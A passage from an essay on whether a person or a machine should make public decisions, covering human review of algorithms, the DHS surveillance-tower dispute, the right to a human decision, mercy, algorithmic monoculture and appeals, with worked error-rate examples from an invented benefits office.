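Green's claim about ability is a little too strong if it means that people cannot oversee machines at all. The doctors in the kidney trial almost never gave up a correct answer after a wrong suggestion, and a small minority of the bail judges improved on their algorithm. These exceptions do not justify a law that assumes the average reviewer will succeed, but they suggest that the conditions of review matter. A law can regulate some of those conditions, such as time and access to evidence.

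Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including explaining a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and keeping it running when the machine fails. An official who rarely corrects the machine could still do some of these well. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to specify the person's role and provide what it requires. For example, someone whose role is to explain decisions needs good explanations from the system, and someone whose role is to slow the process down needs the power to delay it.

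Green would set requirements for agencies rather than simply remove the human. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

In the invented benefits office, that evidence might come from a trial on 1,000 past claims, of which the machine gets 100 wrong. Suppose that reviewers correct 30 of those mistakes but also reverse 18 of the 900 right answers. The office would make 88 mistakes instead of 100, and the reviews would take about 167 hours. It would then have to justify about 14 hours of checking for each mistake avoided or find a better use for the reviewers' time, and could no longer rely on saying that "a human reviews every decision".

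Green's proposal could protect a bad human process from being replaced. The office's staff get 200 claims wrong without the machine, and nobody has made them prove that their methods work. If the office failed to show that its reviewers improved decisions, and so kept the old system, claimants would suffer 200 mistakes instead of 88 or 100. The comparison should therefore include the existing process. Green's demand that agencies justify using an algorithm at all allows this comparison, but a legislature would have to write it into the law.

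An agency could also design an easy trial, with obvious errors and rested reviewers. Public review offers some protection against this if outsiders can see the data.

### The dispute over Homeland Security

A dispute over the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows how these ideas apply to an actual rule, memo M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. The memo sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include an assessment of the system's effects, training for staff and a chance to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

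The memo presumes that several DHS tools are high-impact, but DHS decided they were not, arguing that it did not fully rely on their outputs. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls this a loophole. She is an analyst at Democracy Forward, an American legal advocacy group, and openly opposes the department's immigration policy, so she represents one side of the dispute.

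Froude's best example is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. Cameras on the tower watch the border, and software picks out moving objects, judges whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says the software only signals that it has detected something it has learned to recognise. Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where the department sends armed officers.

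Part of her argument is too broad, because if any influence on a decision were enough, nearly every tool would be high-impact and the category would be useless. She says that people cannot unsee an AI output, so it necessarily affects whatever they do next. That is probably true, but it is equally true of a telephone tip or a weather forecast.

Treating the decision to send agents and the decision to arrest someone separately makes the dispute easier to settle. By the time agents make an arrest, they have seen the person and can ask questions, so they have evidence of their own. When they set out, the alert may be all they have. DHS's case is therefore reasonable for arrests but poor for decisions about where to send agents. It is still disputed whether being stopped by armed officers in itself significantly affects someone's rights. Froude thinks it can, and that seems right for a person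 who is doing nothing wrong.

DHS's stated reason, "We do not fully rely on it," also does not meet the memo's test. It would answer a rule about solely automated decisions, like the EU's Article 22. The memo covers output that is *a* principal basis for a decision, even if there are other bases and a human makes the final choice. Under the approach the Court of Justice took to SCHUFA, the useful evidence would be how much agents rely on the alerts in practice.

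DHS could find that out from its own records. If agents responded to 95 of every 100 alerts and seldom went anywhere without one, the software would in effect be choosing where they go. If they ignored half the alerts because of what they knew about the area, DHS's description would be much more convincing. DHS can now classify a tower as low-impact by asserting that human review works, which exempts the tower from the assessment that might have tested the assertion. Under Green's proposal, DHS would have to produce evidence that human review works before relying on it.

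## When should a person decide even if the machine is more accurate?

In the invented benefits office, the staff would get 200 of the 1,000 claims wrong if they decided them all, and the machine would get 100 wrong. In the original figures, the staff wrongly refused fewer people than the machine did, which could be reason enough to prefer them. To make the choice harder, suppose instead that the machine halves both kinds of mistake, wrongly refusing 30 entitled people rather than 60 and wrongly granting 70 claims rather than 140.

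Insisting on human decisions then means that 30 more families go without money they are legally entitled to, and the public pays 70 more claims that it doesn't owe. Anyone who thinks a principle justifies these extra errors should be willing to defend it to those families.

### Decisions without a right answer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought some tasks should stay with people however well computers did them. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that a computer might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but only on a basis no human being should accept. He concluded that people should not give computers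 tasks that demand wisdom.

It is hard to know which tasks should be left to a person even when a machine is more accurate. If an officer misreads a payslip and a family loses its rent money, the officer's wisdom does little to make up for the loss.

The philosopher Scott Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, proposes a clearer rule, that machines should not make value judgements. A machine could report that a claimant's father fell ill in March and that she resigned in April, but a person would decide whether she had "good reason" to leave. His later paper, *What machines shouldn't do*, gives four reasons for this rule. Nobody can measure how well a machine makes value judgements, and machines lack the moral agency that such judgements require. Machines also should not be in a position to change people's values. Finally, people assess a value judgement by the considerations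 behind it, which current AI cannot provide.

The point about measurement calls into question whether the machine is more accurate at all. If the only check on "good reason" is what a panel would say, a score of 90% means that the machine predicts the panel's answer 90% of the time. But the officers' accuracy would have to be measured the same way, so this doesn't favour either side. The point about considerations is weaker than it was, because AI models now write fluent reasons for their answers, though those reasons may not be what produced the answers.

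Robbins's worry about values seems the most serious. A machine that decides 100,000 claims effectively settles what "good reason" means, and claimants will start to plan around its decisions. That is a strong argument for having people set and revise the standard. It is less clear that a person must also apply it when hundreds of claimants give the same reason, such as a sick parent.

### Judges who could be judged

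Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that, in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way, so that they decide knowing they could have been in the other person's place. Their main example is the jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour could later face a jury, but a machine can't be put on trial. They suggest the legal system will be ready for mach 
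ine judges when machines can also be defendants. They intend this argument to hold even if machines become better by every practical measure.

Most officials fit this ideal less well than jurors do. A benefits officer may one day need the benefit, but few bail judges will ever wait in jail for a trial. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, also replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the danger is that officials impose burdens they would never bear, the legislators who approve a machine could be subject to its decisions like everyone else.

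A defendant usually cares more about the verdict than about who reaches it. Nobody can currently count juries' mistakes well enough to compare them with a machine's. But if a machine convicted half as many innocent people as juries do, an innocent prisoner could fairly ask why he should lose ten years of his life to be judged by people who are subject to the same law. One answer is that a guilty verdict is also the community's condemnation, which only its members can express. That is a good reason to keep juries, but it doesn't apply to calculating a payslip.

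### Reasons and mercy

Someone who has lost a benefit can ask an officer for her reasons, and the officer may have to defend them to a manager or a court. But the reasons may not be her own if an AI program recommended the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The program analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends an outcome. A human referee signs the ruling if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. A referee who signs after five minutes avoids an investigation but is responsible for reasons she didn't work out.

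The law professor Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that even conscientious judges give the explanations that critics demand of machines. She imagines a judge torn equally between two theories of how judges should decide, one under which the claimant obviously wins and one under which the defendant does. The judge may reasonably toss a coin to choose a theory, but can't say so in the ruling, because the case isn't close under either one. The ruling therefore gives the chosen theory's reasons for the outcome, which aren't why the judge chose that theory. Judges are rarely torn so equally, but Cox argues that the same gap between stated and actual reasons appears when a judge merely leans towards one theory.

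This removes one argument for human judges, but written reasons are still useful. A claimant can check whether the reasons support the result, and an appeal court can overturn the ruling if they don't, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that mercy is possible because the person deciding can imagine changing places with the person being judged, and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. Mercy differs from correcting an error. If an officer refuses a claimant because her file omits that she left her job after her employer threatened her, the refusal is a mistake. If she missed a deadline without a valid excuse, but the officer overlooks it because her husband has just died, that is mercy. A machine could follow a rule that accepts late claims from the newly widowed, but accepting them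 would then not be mercy, because the rule would entitle them to it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right if nobody is entitled to it. Officials may also be more merciful to people they find sympathetic. Mercy doesn't require a person to make the first decision, since an official can cancel a debt or accept a late form after the machine has acted. The law must permit mercy, however. Dutch officials made decisions about childcare benefit themselves, and many families still received no mercy.

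### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq's broader argument starts from the fact that people design every machine, choose its data and set its goal, so a right to *some* human involvement would change nothing. The right is meaningful only if it requires a person to consider the case after the machine has classified it, as European data-protection law sometimes does on request. Huq then asks what this review would achieve.

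Having a person decide might not increase dignity. A welfare claimant has to describe her troubles to an official, a powerful stranger who may be rushed or dislike her. Huq suggests that an impersonal machine could be less humiliating, and cites users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. One chatbot is weak evidence, but the suggestion is plausible for people whom officials have often treated with contempt.

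Huq's argument about errors is harder to answer. He says a policy must be judged by all its mistakes, including those that human reviewers introduce. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing help after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. A right to human review would help people like her, but if reviewers add more errors than they remove, it would harm a larger number of unidentified people.

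Huq supports this with the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula that judges had to follow until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Research he cites found that differences between judges then roughly doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could get six months more. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. Huq doubts that the greater variation came from judges tailoring sentences to each offender, though he acknowledges that it could have.

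Huq is less convincing about blame. Suppose that 90% of claimants with a certain pattern of bank deposits are hiding income. An office can reasonably use the pattern to choose whom to check. But if it punishes claimants for fraud on the pattern alone, those who fit it will be punished whether or not they are honest, so the penalty gives them no reason to be honest. Huq treats this loss of deterrence as the government's problem, but an innocent person punished for resembling guilty ones surely has a complaint of her own. To answer that complaint, the office needs to look at evidence about her own account, and an officer who saw only the pattern would do no better than the machine.

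Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to mean that the machine should not rely on flawed data, should meet the industry's usual standards, and should respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. He also thought in 2020 that machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, so he and Robbins disagree less than they first appear to.

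Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguing for machines from people's failings, because decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Cox has a more exact objection, which is that designers may not know what a better decision is. Suppose a designer is 60% sure that a strict reading of "good reason" is correct and 40% sure that a generous one is. For a claimant facing eviction, suppose that a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrong payment:

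expected harm of refusing = 40% × 10 = 4

expected harm of paying = 60% × 1 = 0.6

A machine built to apply the more likely interpretation refuses the claimant, although paying her is clearly the better choice. An officer who judges each claim individually can notice that this one has higher stakes.

A programmer could put the same calculation into the machine, and Cox notes that engineers have begun working on systems that are uncertain about their goals. But she points out that choosing a machine settles many cases at once. Drivers do well to decide beforehand not to swerve for squirrels, but that rule fails when they meet a kangaroo. A machine that handles squirrels better than any person may still be the right choice if kangaroos are rare enough. If strange cases are common, or mistakes in them would do great harm, it is worth losing some accuracy to leave more of the decisions open.

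### When everyone uses the same machine

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can be the best choice for each organisation and still make the organisations worse off together. In their model, firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use the shared algorithm or its own human evaluator. If two firms use the same ranking, the second to choose gets the highest-ranked applicant left. Its own evaluator might instead find a good applicant whom the ranking had underrated. That second opinion can be worth more than the algorithm's greater accuracy.

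Applicants also have reason to worry when many employers use the same model, because one mistake can shut them out everywhere. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that is wrong only 10% of the time, and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is one in ten. The model halves the number of wrongful rejections but concentrates them on the same people.

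Human employers can also make the same mistakes as each other, because they can share a prejudice against an accent or a gap in a CV. Some applicants therefore faced the same unfair judgement from many employers even before hiring was automated. Buying different models may not fully solve the problem. Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial AI systems for text, speech and images in 2023, and found some inputs that every system available for the task got wrong.

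This is an argument for variety, and human evaluators are one way to provide it. It applies more to employers and lenders than to a benefits office, because a claimant can't take her claim to another government. But she might get a different officer if she reapplies, while an unchanged machine would give her the same answer.

### Losing the ability to correct the machine

An institution can also lose its collective ability to judge cases, even if no individual officer forgets anything. The benefits office's machine learned from claims that people had decided. If the machine decides every new claim, the new records will contain only its own decisions. When unfamiliar kinds of work appear, nobody in the office will be working out what counts as a good reason to leave them. After ten years, the office might struggle to assemble a panel that could tell whether the machine was wrong, because the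 experienced officers would have left and the office would have trained no successors.

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that the law can stop developing if machines decide court cases. Judges often work out what a vague phrase means by deciding one case after another and publishing their reasons. Huq accepts that a machine might refine its own classifications without producing guidance that anyone else can use. He answers that legislatures or other bodies could keep the law up to date. They could do so if they have the time and can see what the machine is doing.

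This argument can justify keeping some human decisions, but not necessarily all of them. If the office gives officers a random 50 of every 1,000 claims, they make about ten mistakes where the machine would have made five. Preserving the ability to judge therefore adds about five errors, instead of the 100 it would add if officers decided every claim. If the office also used these 50 claims for its random audits of the machine, the panel that checks them would correct some of the officers' mistakes. The office would also have to give the officers hard claims to discuss and let their conclusions change the machine, or their judging would be only for show.

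### What people think is fair

Shany (2023), who examines the proposed right to a human decision, writes that lawmakers have justified new human rights partly by pointing to broad political support. Public opinion therefore affects whether such a right succeeds, even if it can't show that the right is a good idea.

Some research suggests that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Lat calls this difference the "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found such a gap in two experiments published in 2022. It narrowed when the AI judge offered a hearing and gave decisions people could interpret. The gap also seemed to depend heavily on people's beliefs that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough.

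If people dislike machine decisions because they think machines make more errors, learning the error rates should reduce that dislike. Experiments suggest that it would shrink but not disappear. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law and war, even when the outcomes were good. Stressing the machine's expertise reduced the dislike but did not remove it. In health care, Chiara Longoni and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave less weight to differences in performance when a provider was automated. These were mostly hypothetical choices, made before AI models became widely used. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually ask for decisions by AI.

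Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning model to predict which homes had dangerous water pipes, but abandoned it in 2018 under pressure from residents. The Atlantic reported that crews found pipes to replace in about 70% of their digs in 2017 and about 15% the following year. That is 550 fewer bad pipes removed for every 1,000 holes dug. Many residents presumably wanted certainty about their own homes, which is reasonable, but neighbours with lead pipes had to wait longer as a result.

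An office could let each claimant choose whether a person or the machine decides her claim. An entitled claimant who chose a person would double her risk of wrongful refusal, from 4.3% to 8.6%, but she would be accepting that risk for herself. But people who were not entitled would also have reason to choose a person, since the staff wrongly pay 47% of them and the machine only 23%.

### A decision or an appeal?

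People can get much of what they want from a human decision-maker by appealing to one after the machine has decided. The person hearing the appeal can consider new facts, explain the refusal and show mercy if the law allows it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for the system as a whole.

In the benefits office, the machine refuses 260 people, 30 of them wrongly. Suppose 15 of those 30 appeal, as do 46 of the 230 it refused correctly, and officers decide the appeals with their usual error rates.

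| | Staff decide everything | Machine alone | Machine, then appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 60 | 30 | 16 |
| Wrongful grants | 140 | 70 | 91 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 100 | 107 |
| Staff time at ten minutes a claim | 167 hours | None | 10 hours |

Huq's warning is correct here, because the appeals correct 14 wrongful refusals but add 21 wrongful grants. They are still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant. More importantly, the office makes far fewer mistakes of both kinds than it would if people decided every case, and everyone who asks for a human decision gets one. The office could spend a full hour on each of the 61 appeals and still save more than 100 hours.

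The other 15 wrongly refused people never appeal, and Huq expects wealth, education and social class to affect who does. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" for a related problem, in which well-off people get human attention while everyone else gets the automated version. An appeal that requires a lawyer would favor well-off people in this way. Having an officer take down the claimant's reasons by phone would reduce that advantage.

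In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the existing European right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes involving people before, after and above the loop instead of relying on a person inside it. In a benefits office, that could mean that claimants help write the standard for "good reason", officers hear appeals, and an outside body can suspend the machine.

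Some decisions cause harm before anyone can appeal, and one remedy is to delay their effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because people without money can't easily wait for a later one. As a result, the government has to keep paying some people who turn out not to be entitled while they wait for a hearing.

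When a weapon is about to strike, the decision can't be delayed. That alone isn't a reason to have a person make it, because a more accurate machine would kill fewer people by mistake. The case for a person has to rest on the belief that only someone who can be held accountable for a killing may order it. Anyone who holds that belief should be prepared to say how many additional mistaken deaths they would accept to keep the decision with a person.
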